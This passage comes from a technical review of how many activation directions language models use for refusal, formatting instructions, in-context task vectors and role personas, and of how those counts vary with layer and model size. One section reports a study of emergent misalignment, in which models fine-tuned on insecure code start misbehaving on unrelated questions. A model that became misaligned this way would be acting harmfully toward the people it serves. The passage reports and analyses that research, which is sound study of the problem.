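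He then fine-tuned copies of the model to refuse harmless chemistry questions, with each copy's training refusals using between 1 and 16 different opening words. More varied openings led to a higher stable rank, and removing one direction then had less effect on refusal. If this holds in larger models, a single dominant refusal direction could partly result from training on thousands of answers that begin with "I'm sorry".

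### Directions for formatting

The vectors that Stolfo and colleagues computed for formatting instructions appear to carry specific content. To see which words each vector favours, they multiplied it by the matrix that a model uses to turn its last hidden state into scores for the next token. In Phi-3, the JSON vector favoured curly brackets and the word "json", the lowercase vector favoured "lower", and the German vector favoured common German words.

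When two unrelated requests both asked for an answer in Urdu, their hidden states were more alike than those for a single request with and without that instruction. An instruction to put the answer in quotation marks had a similar but weaker effect.

One vector may also cover a range of related instructions. Stolfo and colleagues treated answer length as continuous and varied how strongly they added the vector, whereas a request for JSON needs only a single setting. "Use three sentences" and "use ten sentences" could then share a direction, even if JSON, lowercase and German each need their own. If so, the number of formatting directions would grow with the number of different properties that prompts specify, which would be much slower than the growth in the number of prompts.

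## How many directions do in-context tasks need?

Worked examples in a prompt can also set a task, without any instruction. Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, studied 30 addition tasks set this way. In each of the three attention heads that mattered most, six directions explained 97 percent of the variance between tasks. Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, found 45 to 92 directions for tasks such as naming a country's capital. These counts are probably larger because many of the directions separate possible answers, such as Lima and Tokyo, rather than tasks.

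### How worked examples become a task vector

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", where the answer is "Yellow". They tested whether the model condenses the examples into a single vector before it applies the rule to corn. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Give the model the examples, followed by an unrelated query such as "Plum →". This dummy query keeps information about the real query out of the vector.
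2. Record the hidden state at the final arrow after a chosen layer. This is the task vector.
3. Run the model on "Corn →" alone, without any examples.
4. At the same layer, replace the arrow's hidden state with the task vector, and let the remaining layers finish the computation.

The researchers tried different layers and kept the one that gave the best accuracy, which was near the middle of the network. Across 18 tasks and seven models, the procedure kept around 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy the models reached with examples in the prompt. With neither examples nor a task vector, accuracy was only 10 to 20 percent. The vector could also override examples. When the prompt showed how to give the next letter of the alphabet but the researchers inserted the vector for capitalising letters, the model capitalised correctly 77 percent of the time. All the tasks had one-token answers, so the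 result may not hold for longer ones.

In the same month, Todd and colleagues published *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), which builds the vector from attention heads, the parallel units of a layer's attention that each add their own vector to the residual stream. Todd and colleagues selected the heads that contributed most to the right answer, averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts for one task, and summed the averages. Adding this function vector to the residual stream made the model perform the task without examples. In some cases, a vector that merely favoured the same answer words also had an effect, but it recovered only part of the function vector's.

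*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) mentions a third method from the same period, the in-context vectors of Liu and colleagues (2023). That method subtracts the hidden states of paired examples and takes the first principal direction of the differences. It gives one direction per task by design, so it can't show whether a task needs more than one.

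Todd and colleagues ranked heads by their individual effects. Hu and colleagues later improved the choice of heads by searching for a set that works well together. On addition in Llama-3-8B-instruct, the 33 heads from this joint search gave 85 percent accuracy, compared with 31 percent for the top 33 from the individual ranking and 87 percent for the model with examples.

A model may also infer a task without storing it in one place. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers from scratch and found that task vectors emerged, but often only weakly. In deeper models, the task information seemed to spread across layers.

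The number of directions depends on whether the researcher varies the examples for one task, the task itself, or the query the model applies the task to.

### How much does the vector vary between sets of examples?

A prompt that uses France and Japan to show the capitals task gives a slightly different vector from one that uses Kenya and Chile. Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors for each task in LLaMA 7B and found that vectors for the same task lay closer together than vectors for different tasks.

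Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, traced function vectors to the individual examples. They blocked attention so that the last token could draw only on the query and one example, which gave a separate vector for each example. A weighted sum of these vectors came close to the vector from the full prompt, even with the same weights for every prompt. The average cosine similarity was at least 0.925, and the sum explained at least 87.5 percent of the variance.

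If the full vector is roughly an average over independent examples, its variance should halve each time the number of examples doubles. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *From Compression to Expansion*, found roughly this decline in simple tasks on letters and lists. They also found that a task's average vector worked better than vectors from single prompts, which suggests that much of the variation is noise.

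Some of it, however, reflects real ambiguity in the examples, since "A → A" fits both copying a letter and capitalising it. Wang and colleagues found that when prompts mixed ambiguous and unambiguous examples, the attention heads gave more weight to the unambiguous ones.

Jiang and colleagues summed the variance over all directions, so we can't tell from their result how many directions the variation uses. But it does suggest that a count of directions between tasks should start from an average over each task's prompts, because a table with one row per prompt would mix differences between tasks with differences between sets of examples. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) reports a similar problem with unaveraged hidden states, which varied about as much with the current token as with the task, so the leading principal components mixed the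 two.

In *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems*, Lee and Vijayan (2026) found that 30 components accounted for 40 to 90 percent of the variance in each of six tasks. Each row of their tables was a single token from prompts for one task, so the figure describes variation within a task, not the number of directions that separate tasks.

### How many directions separate different tasks?

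Hu and colleagues chose additions because a query such as 12 doesn't show which number to add, whereas "Peru" suggests the answer Lima even without examples. Each of their prompts had five examples of adding the same number k, such as "5 → 8" and "20 → 23" for k = 3. They used every k from 1 to 30.

The researchers narrowed the search from the model's 1,024 attention heads to three, in layers 13 and 15. For each of 30 tasks, they averaged each head's output over 100 prompts, which gave 30 vectors of 128 dimensions per head. After centring, a head's 30 vectors can vary in at most 29 directions, and six of these held 97 percent of the variance. Keeping only the part of each vector along its head's six directions gave 76 percent accuracy, compared with 79 percent for the full vectors.

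A single number identifies each of these tasks, so why do the vectors need six directions? As k increases, they follow waves instead of moving along a straight line. Take two coordinates that repeat every ten steps:

cos(2πk/10) and sin(2πk/10)

For tasks of the form "add k", Hu and colleagues found six directions that vary in waves as k changes, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50. The two with period 10 arrange the tasks in a circle on which "add 3", "add 13" and "add 23" share a point. They encode the last digit of k but not the tens digit, which the waves with longer periods can supply. In Del Giudice's terms, the intrinsic dimensionality is one, but the effective dimensionality can be as high as six.

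The count of six is also for a single head, and the model adds the outputs of all three heads. If the coordinates in every head follow the same six functions of k, the summed vectors still lie mostly along six directions. If the functions differ between heads, the summed vectors could vary along as many as 18 directions.

These tasks are unusually similar, which probably keeps the count low. "Add 3" and "add 13" can share directions because they change the last digit in the same way, but finding antonyms and naming capitals have no such structure in common. A list of unrelated tasks might need a new direction for nearly every task. Hendel and colleagues found that tasks in the same category, such as translation, lay near each other, so those tasks may share some directions. Their plot of 18 tasks can't be used to count directions, because it was made with t-SNE, which places similar vectors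 close together but doesn't preserve variances.

The format of the examples can also dominate the result. In Llama 3.1 70B, *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) found that function vectors clustered by prompt format rather than by concept. Vectors within one format had an average cosine of 0.90, so if they are equally long, about 90 percent of their squared length lies along one shared direction. Principal component analysis would discard that direction within a single format but could rank it first when formats are mixed. The paper also built vectors from heads chosen for how well they track the concept, and these depended much less on format.

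### How many directions does the model need to perform one task?

Hendel and colleagues found that inserting one vector was usually enough to make a model perform a task. Tang and colleagues instead asked which part of a hidden state carries the examples' effect on a particular answer. They used 34 relations, such as country to capital, with 12 examples per prompt. For each query, they compared a clean prompt with one they had corrupted to destroy the rule, for example by shuffling the answers.

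Tang and colleagues measured hidden states at the last token of the query, at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers. Let H be the table of these states for n clean prompts, and Y the matching table of vectors the model uses to score the first token of each correct answer. The singular value decomposition of HᵀY/n gives the directions in which hidden states vary most strongly together with the answers. They kept enough of these directions to cover 98 percent of the sum of squared singular values, and called the space they span a concept subspace. It had 73 dimensions in the main experiment.

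They then copied only this part of the clean state into the corrupted run:

h = h_corrupted + P(h_clean − h_corrupted)

where P projects a vector onto the concept subspace. Recovery is the gain in accuracy as a share of the gap between the unpatched run and the clean prompt.

| Model and tasks | Directions | No patch | Subspace patched | Whole state patched | Clean prompt | Recovery by subspace |
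|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, 34 relations | 73 of 4,096 | 40.0% | 60.5% | 65.5% | 66.0% | 78.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, factual relations | 45 of 3,584 | 32.5% | 53.0% | 57.0% | 57.0% | 83.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, translation into French or Spanish | 92 of 4,096 | About 0% | 29.6% | 52.6% | 73.0% | 40.5% |

In the main experiment, copying the other 4,023 dimensions recovered nothing. Attempts to switch the model from one relation to another succeeded in 58.8 percent of cases with the learned subspace, compared with 2.3 percent with a random subspace of the same size and 3.3 percent with one learned from unrelated tasks. The size of the subspace therefore can't explain its effect.

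However, differences between the tasks' averages can't account for most of the 73 directions. The averages of 34 relations differ along at most 33 directions, so at least 40 dimensions of the subspace are perpendicular to all those differences. The translation experiment had only two rules, French and Spanish, whose averages differ along a single line, yet its subspace had 92 dimensions.

The extra dimensions probably distinguish answers. Tang and colleagues fitted the subspace to answer tokens, and the clean run used the same query as the corrupted one. By layer 30, the clean run's hidden state may already contain "Lima", so copying it could transfer the answer rather than the rule for finding it. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) give a reason to expect the subspace to mix task and answer information. In *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, they found that some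 attention heads align hidden states with a task subspace, while others rotate them within it towards the correct label. Patching from a clean run with a dummy query, as Hendel and colleagues did, would help separate the rule from the answer.

The subspace also carries some information about the relation. Tang and colleagues wrote prompts for the same relations in three formats and subtracted the hidden state without examples from the hidden state with examples. Within the subspace, these shifts grouped clearly by relation and not by format. Outside it, they grouped weakly by format and hardly at all by relation.

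The rest of the hidden state also carries information about the task. In another test, the researchers took the shift caused by 12 examples and added parts of it to a run with no examples. The part inside the subspace gave about 66 percent accuracy and the part outside it gave 58 percent, compared with 75 percent for the full prompt. When the shift came from a single example, the part outside gave only 39 percent. The subspace hardly grew with the number of examples, staying between 68 and 74 dimensions for prompts with 2 to 12 examples.

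As few as three directions can be enough to disrupt a task. Lee and Vijayan shifted the last separator token along the three components that best predicted the answer tokens. This changed the model's answer in at least 70 percent of trials in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task. An equally large shift along the three least predictive components changed the answer in at most 25 percent of trials. But the model may still need many other directions to perform the task correctly.

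### Which mappings can a single vector not carry?

Dong and colleagues argue that a task vector acts like one worked example, formed by blending all the examples in the prompt. If the examples are pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and the blend gives them weights βᵢ, the merged example is

x* = Σβᵢxᵢ and y* = Σβᵢyᵢ

They proved results about how such blends arise in transformers with simplified, linear attention. In the simplest such model, the merged example produces the rank-one mapping W = y*x*ᵀ, up to scale. For any query x, the output is y* multiplied by the number x*·x, so every output lies on the same line.

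The simplest mapping that this rules out is a swap. If lowercase a is (1, 0) and capital A is (0, 1), the matrix W that turns each into the other has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), so its rank is two. A rank-one matrix can't do this because it sends all inputs to one line through the origin, and no such line contains both (1, 0) and (0, 1).

More generally, suppose Wx = y and Wy = x for non-zero vectors x and y. If W has rank one, both outputs lie on one line, so y = cx for some number c. Then x = Wy = cWx = cy = c²x, so c is 1 or −1. A rank-one matrix can therefore swap two non-zero vectors only if they are identical or exact opposites.

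Dong and colleagues tested this prediction in Llama-7B with ten examples per prompt. The swap tasks mixed examples of a mapping and its reverse, such as "a → A" and "B → b".

| Task | Accuracy with examples | Accuracy with task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Lowercase to capital | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Capital to lowercase | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Swap lowercase and capital | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Swap present tense and gerund | 0.80 | 0.41 |
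| Copy a letter | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Give the antonym | 0.83 | 0.73 |

With the task vector for the letter swap, the model could produce the right letter but not the right case. Copying and antonyms worked much better, as predicted if copying means the output equals the input (x = y) and antonyms are roughly opposite vectors.

The experiment supports the prediction about swaps more strongly than it supports the explanation. A literal rank-one mapping couldn't capitalise all 26 letters, because it would send them to one line, yet a single task vector let the model capitalise letters with 91 percent accuracy. The later layers must therefore supply much of the mapping. The dummy query could also explain the failure on the swap. If the vector comes from a prompt that ends in a lowercase letter, it may carry only the instruction to capitalise, which would give about 50 percent accuracy on the swap.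 Comparing vectors from lowercase and capital dummy queries would test this.

Dong and colleagues found that using several task vectors helped a little. They inserted a different vector at every arrow in a prompt with four examples. Llama-13B's average accuracy on swap tasks was 72.5 percent with this method, 70.4 percent with one vector, and 67.2 percent with the examples alone.

A single vector can hold more than these results suggest if researchers optimise it directly instead of extracting it from a prompt. *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026) trained single vectors that each made a Llama model perform a group of tasks, and found no measurable loss of accuracy for groups of up to nine tasks. The limit that Dong and colleagues found may therefore come from how a model combines examples, not from a lack of room in the hidden state.

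"Rank" here describes the mapping from queries to answers, not the number of directions the task vectors span together. A hundred task vectors could each encode a rank-one mapping and still point in a hundred independent directions.

### Do tasks and roles share a direction?

The six directions for additions don't show that tasks need fewer directions than roles. Hu and colleagues analysed the outputs of single attention heads, while the 4, 8 and 19 directions for roles come from whole hidden states and a 70 percent threshold. The thirty addition tasks also differ only in the number added, whereas roles such as pirate and lawyer differ in many ways.

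Tasks could still share a direction from "no task" to "task given", similar to the Assistant Axis. The addition tasks provide slight evidence of one. When Hu and colleagues replaced the outputs of 30 of their 33 heads with an average over all values of k, accuracy fell only from 85 to 79 percent. Those heads mainly contribute the same signal for every addition. They suspect that much of this signal concerns format, such as making the answer a number, so it may not extend to tasks with other kinds of answer. Centring removes the signal, so it isn't among the six directions.

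Jiang and colleagues plotted two tasks that shared the same query. Both started at the same point with no examples, and each moved away in its own direction as the number of examples grew. This doesn't settle whether the shifts share a common axis. If n shifts have equal lengths and are mutually perpendicular, the direction of their average accounts for 1/n of their total squared length, which is half for two tasks and 1 percent for a hundred. A share that stays large as researchers add more varied tasks would be evidence for a common axis.

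Role prompts give instructions, while task vectors usually come from examples, so a comparison between roles and tasks also has to account for the form of the prompt. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extracted function vectors from both instructions and examples. The two kinds of vector relied on partly different attention heads, and adding the instruction vector brought benefits beyond those of the example vector. A difference in the number of directions that roles and tasks need could therefore come from using instructions rather than examples.

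To separate these effects, researchers could give one model the same short queries under role instructions, task instructions, worked examples and examples with shuffled answers. They would record the hidden state at one layer, at the last token before the answer, and average it over the queries for each prompt. Subtracting the average for shuffled examples from the average for worked examples would give a "task given" direction that reflects more than the presence of examples. The cosine between this direction and the average shift for roles would show whether the two lie along the same axis.

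The remaining differences need a separate comparison. Let P project onto the leading components of the role vectors, and let dᵢ be the difference between task i's vector and the average task vector. The share of the variance between tasks that lies in persona space is

Σ|Pdᵢ|² / Σ|dᵢ|²

If this share is close to 1, the directions that separate roles also separate tasks. If it is close to 0, describing both would take roughly as many directions as the two counts added together.

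## Does the number change with layer and model size?

Larger models tend to spread roles over more directions than smaller models from the same family, but differences between families can be larger than differences due to size. On the same 75 roles, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has a higher participation ratio than a Qwen model with four times as many parameters. The counts of 4, 8 and 19 rise with model size, but they come from three families, so they are weak evidence about the effect of size. The effect of the layer is less clear, because most researchers have counted at only one layer per model.

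### One thousand personas at 94 layers

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente measured the participation ratio at every layer of Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token. Each of their 1,000 prompts began "You are roleplaying as the following persona", followed by a description such as "a senior tour guide specialized in Himalayan flora". They recorded the hidden state at the final token of each prompt, which gave them 1,000 vectors for each of the 94 layers.

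Their main result concerns fine-tuning. They plot the original model's ratio at each layer, but their text gives only changes relative to it, so we have no stated value to compare with the 4, 8 and 19.

A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as code with security holes, often starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. One explanation is that the model has switched to a darker character. Costa and Vicente propose that the training also damages the model's ability to keep characters apart, which they call persona-model collapse.

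For behavioural evidence, they had each model answer a questionnaire about moral values in the role of 100 personas. In all four model families they tested, the versions fine-tuned on insecure code chose extreme ratings more often and gave more varied answers when a question was repeated. GPT-4o, for example, chose an extreme rating 19 percent of the time before fine-tuning, 48 percent after fine-tuning on secure code, and 73 percent after fine-tuning on insecure code.

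To find out whether the hidden states had also changed, they compared three versions of Qwen3-235B. GPT-4o scored each version's answers to open-ended questions from 0 to 100, and the table shows these scores.

| Version of Qwen3-235B | Alignment | Coherence | Participation ratio at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 98.8 | Baseline |
| Fine-tuned on secure code | 82.1 | 45.6 | About 3.5% lower |
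| Fine-tuned on insecure code | 61.0 | 51.2 | 10.5% lower |

The insecure code had a small, uneven effect in most layers. Averaged over all 94 layers, the insecure version's change was 0.52 percentage points more negative than the secure version's. The gap was clearest in the final layers and reached about 7 points at the last one.

The comparison uses one training run for each kind of code. Costa and Vicente repeated their calculation 60 times with a random 80 percent of the personas, which tests whether the result depends on the choice of personas but not how much the ratio would vary if they trained the same version again. The secure version is also an imperfect control, because its coherence fell by more than half. The insecure version was slightly more coherent, so general damage doesn't easily explain its lower ratio, but both versions had moved a long way from the original.

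### What a lower ratio can mean

Costa and Vicente wanted a measure that would distinguish a collapse from a change of character. Centring removes anything that fine-tuning adds equally to every persona, so a uniform shift towards a darker character can't explain the 10.5 percent fall. They acknowledge that a real change of character could be less uniform.

But the ratio does not detect a uniform collapse. If training moved every persona halfway towards the same dark character, the differences between personas would shrink by half, but the ratio would stay the same because it does not depend on their overall size.

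Conversely, the ratio can fall even when every distinction between personas remains. Ten directions with a variance of 1 each have a ratio of 10. If one direction vanishes, the ratio drops to 9. If one direction's variance instead grows from 1 to 2.3, the ratio drops to 8.9, although all ten directions remain. The second case is plausible because average questionnaire ratings differed more between personas after the insecure fine-tuning than before it. Reporting the total variance with the ratio would help distinguish the two cases, because the total falls to 9 in the first and rises to 11.3 in the second.

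The clearest effect is at the last layer. The model turns this layer's hidden state into scores for the next token, so at the end of a prompt the state largely reflects how the reply will begin. A model fine-tuned only on code might begin its replies the same way for many personas. The ratio at the last layer would then fall even if earlier layers still separated the personas, which would fit the small effect Costa and Vicente found there. Comparing the most likely first words for each persona would test this explanation.

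### Do the leading components keep their meaning across layers?

A count from one layer is more useful if the same differences between roles dominate at other layers too, and for the first principal component (PC1) they mostly do. Qin and colleagues recomputed their direction from small-scale to large-scale roles at each layer of two 8-billion-parameter models and compared it with PC1 at the same layer. The cosine similarity stayed at about 0.97 to 0.99 in Qwen3-8B and 0.96 to 0.99 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

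The results are less stable in the early layers. In both models, the five levels of social scale first appeared in the right order at layer 3, but the order then broke down for two or three layers. It held from layer 8 onward in Qwen and from layer 6 onward in Llama. Lu and colleagues likewise found that PC1 and the Assistant Axis stay aligned at every layer, though at some layers their cosine similarity is lower than at the middle layer.

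Components that explain less variance may be less stable across layers. In both of Malik and ElSherief's models, the order of the six personas along PC1 changed little between layers. For PC2 and PC3, the average rank correlations between layers were 0.89 and 0.82 in Llama3-8B-Instruct, but only 0.60 and 0.59 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These averages use absolute values because a component's sign is arbitrary, so even random rankings of six personas would average a little under 0.4. The Qwen figures are therefore weak evidence that PC2 and PC3 keep their meaning from layer to layer.

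A component can also keep its meaning while its direction changes. Oskin found that the arrangement of concepts in a 12-layer transformer rotates almost rigidly from one layer to the next. He fitted a rotation to ordinary tokens, and it predicted the concepts' new positions with an R² of 0.93, where 1 would be perfect. Rotating a set of vectors doesn't change the variance of each component, so the number of directions stays the same. A monitor or steering vector built at one layer may therefore fail at another, even if both layers have the same number of directions.

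### How the dimension of hidden states rises and falls with depth

Researchers have published more detailed profiles for hidden states on ordinary text than for personas. In Oskin's small transformers, the participation ratio dips in the middle layers and rises steeply at the end. In his explanation, the model first combines information from different tokens, in directions that have little effect on its output, and then writes its prediction in the last few layers. On average, the model's final choice of next token didn't rank first until layer 9 of 12. The late rise makes sense if the last layers have to separate thousands of possible next words.

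*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a more extreme profile for Pythia-160M, another 12-layer model, based on 65,705 hidden states from 88 articles.

| Where in Pythia-160M | Share of variance on PC1 |
|---|---|
| After the first layer | 9.8% |
| After the third layer | 59.4% |
| After the fifth layer | 93.3% |
| After the ninth layer | 87.3% |
| After the eleventh layer | 45.4% |
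| After the last layer | 64.0% |
| After the final normalisation | 6.0% |

These shares set limits on the participation ratio. The sum of the squared shares is between p₁² and p₁, so the ratio is between 1/p₁ and 1/p₁². After the fifth layer, the ratio is between 1.07 and 1.15. After the final normalisation, which rescales each hidden state before the model predicts a token, it is at least 16.7. In untrained versions of the model with random weights, PC1 held only about 4 to 5 percent at every layer, so the model acquires its dominant direction in training.

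A ratio close to 1 can come from massive activations, even if the model represents more than one thing. These are coordinate values far larger than the rest, and they usually occur at only a few tokens. Suppose one token in a thousand has a value of 1,000 on some coordinate, and all the other tokens have 0 there. Its variance is 0.001 × 0.999 × 1,000², or 999. If all the other directions together have a variance of 75, this coordinate holds 93 percent of the total. Normalisation gives every hidden state a similar length, which removes most of the effect.

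This problem should affect role vectors less, because each one averages over many tokens in many answers, and unusual tokens are probably about as common in one role's answers as in another's. In a table that uses only the final token of each prompt, like the one for Qwen3-235B, a few prompts with extreme values at that token could change the ratio considerably.

We can't assume these profiles hold for personas, because averaging tokens into a role vector removes most of the differences between them. The number of directions for roles could stay level through the middle layers even where the number for individual tokens varies widely.

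### Do 4, 8 and 19 show an effect of size?

The counts that Lu and colleagues report rise with model size, across models of 27, 32 and 70 billion parameters. But the increase from Gemma to Qwen is hard to attribute to size, since the count doubles while the number of parameters grows by less than a fifth.

The models also come from three developers, who used different training data and designs. The models differ in how many role vectors they have and in what share of their roles have two vectors. Each count comes from a single layer.

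The trait counts are a better comparison, because each model has either 239 or 240 trait vectors. Gemma and Qwen both need 4 components, so the twofold gap between them disappears. Llama still needs more, at 7. With only one model from each family, we can't tell whether Llama needs more components because it is larger or because its developers trained it differently.

### What happens within one family?

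Qin and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison for roles. They tested two sizes of Qwen3 and two of Llama 3.1 with the same roles, prompts and questions. They fixed the layers in advance by relative depth, using layers 18 of 36 and 32 of 64 for Qwen3, and layers 18 of 32 and 45 of 80 for Llama 3.1.

*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) compares three sizes of Gemma 2, though it studies emotions instead of roles. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 205,200 short stories, each depicting one of 171 emotions, and Hollowell ran the same stories through every model. For each emotion, he averaged the hidden states from its stories two-thirds of the way through the network and subtracted the average over all the stories. He then removed the main directions along which emotionally neutral dialogues vary.

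The table gives both sets of results, using the base models for Gemma. The last column is the participation ratio of the components other than PC1, which we can calculate from the other two columns as (1 − p₁)² / (1/PR − p₁²).

| Model | Vectors | PC1 share | Participation ratio | Ratio without PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 75 roles | 52.6% | 3.39 | 12 |
| Qwen3-32B | 75 roles | 46.0% | 4.42 | 20 |
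| Llama-3.1-8B | 75 roles | 42.5% | 5.03 | 18 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 roles | 31.2% | 8.56 | 25 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 171 emotions | 31.6% | 6.90 | 10 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 171 emotions | 29.8% | 7.34 | 10 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 171 emotions | 26.7% | 8.39 | 11 |

In all three families, the first principal component (PC1) explains a smaller share of the variance in the larger models, and the participation ratio is higher. For roles, the variance outside PC1 also spreads over more directions. For emotions, that spread hardly changes, so nearly all of the increase in participation ratio comes from PC1's smaller share.

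The participation ratio grows slowly with model size. It rises by 30 percent in Qwen with four times the parameters, by 70 percent in Llama with almost nine times, and by 22 percent in Gemma with more than ten times. If every model followed Llama's trend, the steepest of the three, going from 27 to 32 billion parameters would raise the ratio by about 4 percent, and going from 32 to 70 billion would raise it by about 21 percent. Lu and colleagues' counts rise by 100 percent and 138 percent over the same two steps. The 70% count doesn't have to grow at the same rate as the participation ratio, but size alone seems unlikely to produce gaps this large.

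The ratio varies more with model family than with model size. At 8 billion parameters, it is 5.03 for Llama and 3.39 for Qwen. Even the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reaches only 4.42. Usama and Chang also found larger differences between families than between most sizes in the number of layers a prompt changes.

### Why might a larger model use more directions?

Larger models may be better at playing roles. Each of Qin and colleagues' models wrote its own answers, and a larger model's answers may differ more between roles such as a central banker and a worried parent. Its hidden states would then vary in more ways because the text varies more.

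All the models in Hollowell's study of emotions read identical stories, so larger models being better at playing a part can't explain differences between them. The ratio still rose with size, though more slowly than it did for roles in Qin and colleagues' study. Size may affect the representation itself, and larger models' skill at playing a part may add to that effect when they write their own answers. But emotions and roles are different enough that the slower rise could have other causes.

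Before collecting the data, Hollowell registered a prediction that PC1's share would rise slightly from the smallest model to the largest. The share instead fell by 4.9 percentage points in the base models and 4.6 in the instruction-tuned ones, about 39 standard errors in each case. It also fell without the step that removes neutral directions, so that step didn't cause the drop.

More directions did not make the emotions easier to tell apart. Hollowell assigned new stories to the emotion with the nearest average, which worked about equally well at every model size. PC1's correlation with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is also barely changed, from 0.71 in the smallest base model to 0.72 in the largest.

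A measure of intrinsic dimensionality showed almost no effect of size. The TwoNN method compares the distance from each point to its nearest neighbour, r₁, with the distance to its second nearest, r₂. In a space of many dimensions, these two distances tend to be almost equal, and the dimension is roughly

d ≈ 1 / (average of ln(r₂/r₁))

Hollowell's TwoNN estimate was about 4.3 dimensions for every model. A larger model may therefore arrange emotions on a surface with about the same number of dimensions but bend it through more straight directions. He gives no margin of error, and 171 points are few for this method. Still, researchers who used only TwoNN would have concluded that size makes no difference.

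The ratio may also increase with model size because of differences in training. Google trained the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2 to imitate a larger model, but trained the 27B version from scratch. This difference can't explain the whole increase, because the ratio also rises from 2B to 9B, where the method was the same. Instruction tuning had little effect, as the tuned models' ratios of 6.88, 7.61 and 8.27 were all within 4 percent of those of the matching base models.

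Models of equal size and similar ability can differ severalfold in how many directions their hidden states use, depending on how they are trained. Oskin trained transformers with about 125 million parameters each. When he trained every layer to be readable as a prediction, the participation ratio in the earlier phase of the computation fell from about 25 to 14, but the models did as well as before on his three benchmarks. When he inserted a fixed rotation between this phase and the later one, most training runs reached normal quality with about twice the usual ratio.

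Small models don't always have low counts either. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) examined vectors that represent the tools a model can call, in 12 models from three families. With long lists of tools, it took as many as 164 components to explain 90 percent of the variance in Qwen 3 0.6B. The two smallest Gemma models had lower counts, which rose and fell as the list grew. A count of 4 or 19 for roles is therefore far below any limit set by model size.

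### Does the same relative depth mean the same stage?

Comparing models at the same fraction of their depth assumes that they reach each stage of processing at the same fraction, and Hollowell found a clear exception. He multiplied each emotion vector by the matrix that turns hidden states into scores for tokens, and looked for the emotion's own name among the 10,000 highest-scoring tokens out of 256,000. In the 2B and 9B models, the typical emotion passed this test from the first layer onwards. In both 27B models, it passed only from layer 23, exactly halfway through the network, and the change happened in a single step.

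The arrangement of the emotions in the 27B models also settled at about that layer. The count of 4 comes from Gemma role vectors that Lu and colleagues took from the middle layer of the same model. If roles go through a similar transition, measuring a layer or two earlier or later could give a different count. In a model without such a transition, the choice of layer would matter less.

The apparent effect of model size can depend on which of two neighbouring layers is used. Hollowell used layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, rounding down from 17.33, which is two-thirds of the way through the model's 26 layers. At that layer, PC2 had a correlation of 0.50 with people's ratings of how intense or calm each emotion is, compared with 0.67 in the 27B base model. At layer 18 of the 2B model, the correlation was 0.66, so almost all of the apparent improvement with size came from rounding down.

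Results from the last layer can be similarly misleading. In another comparison, Hollowell found that the final layer of the 27B base model was responsible for an apparent effect of instruction tuning on how stable the emotion vectors were between layers. The clearest result for Qwen3-235B also comes from the last layer, so it needs to be repeated with new training runs before it can support a general claim about personas.

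### A controlled test of size

A convincing test would compare models of at least four sizes from one family. Researchers would choose roles that every model can play and build one vector per role from the same number of answers.

Each model would then go through the procedure twice, first reading the same in-character answers as the other models and then writing its own. If the count rose with size in both runs, that would suggest the increase comes from how larger models represent the role. If it rose only in the second run, the more likely cause would be that larger models write more varied answers.

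The researchers would compute the counts at every layer and compare whole curves, because a single layer can fall before or after a transition. They would report PC1's share, the 70% count, the participation ratio and the total variance, because these can change separately. In the emotion vectors, for example, PC1 shrank while the rest of the spectrum kept nearly the same shape. They would also train the smallest model several times from different random starts to measure how much the count varies when size stays fixed.

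Mixture-of-experts models could help show which kind of size matters, because they use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3-235B stores 235 billion parameters but uses only about 22 billion per token, while Qwen3-32B uses all of its 32 billion. If the number of directions grows with the parameters stored, the same roles should use more directions in Qwen3-235B than in Qwen3-32B. If it grows with the computation per token, they should use slightly fewer.

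## Would the count survive other prompts, more data and a chance comparison?

The low counts for roles don't come from having too few role vectors, since 275 vectors that varied evenly along 100 directions would still give a participation ratio of about 73. The choice of roles matters more, because adding one new kind of character can replace the leading direction without changing the count. Noise, chat formatting and a few very large coordinates can also distort the spectrum, and each study so far has checked for only some of these problems.

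### How much does the number of vectors matter?

A set of n centred vectors can span at most n − 1 directions. Having few vectors also lowers the participation ratio (PR), even when the PR is far below that limit.

Suppose we draw n vectors x₁, …, xₙ at random from a large population of possible roles, with an average of zero and true variances λₖ. The denominator of the participation ratio is the sum of the squared variances. In the sample, it equals

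(1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ (xᵢ·xⱼ)²

Of these n² terms, n(n − 1) pair two different vectors, and their expected value is Σλₖ². The other n terms pair a vector with itself. They equal |xᵢ|⁴, which is close to (Σλₖ)² if the vectors have similar lengths. For large n, the denominator is therefore about

Σλₖ² + (Σλₖ)²/n

The numerator, (Σλₖ)², hardly changes. Dividing the denominator by the numerator gives

1/PR(measured) ≈ 1/PR(true) + 1/n

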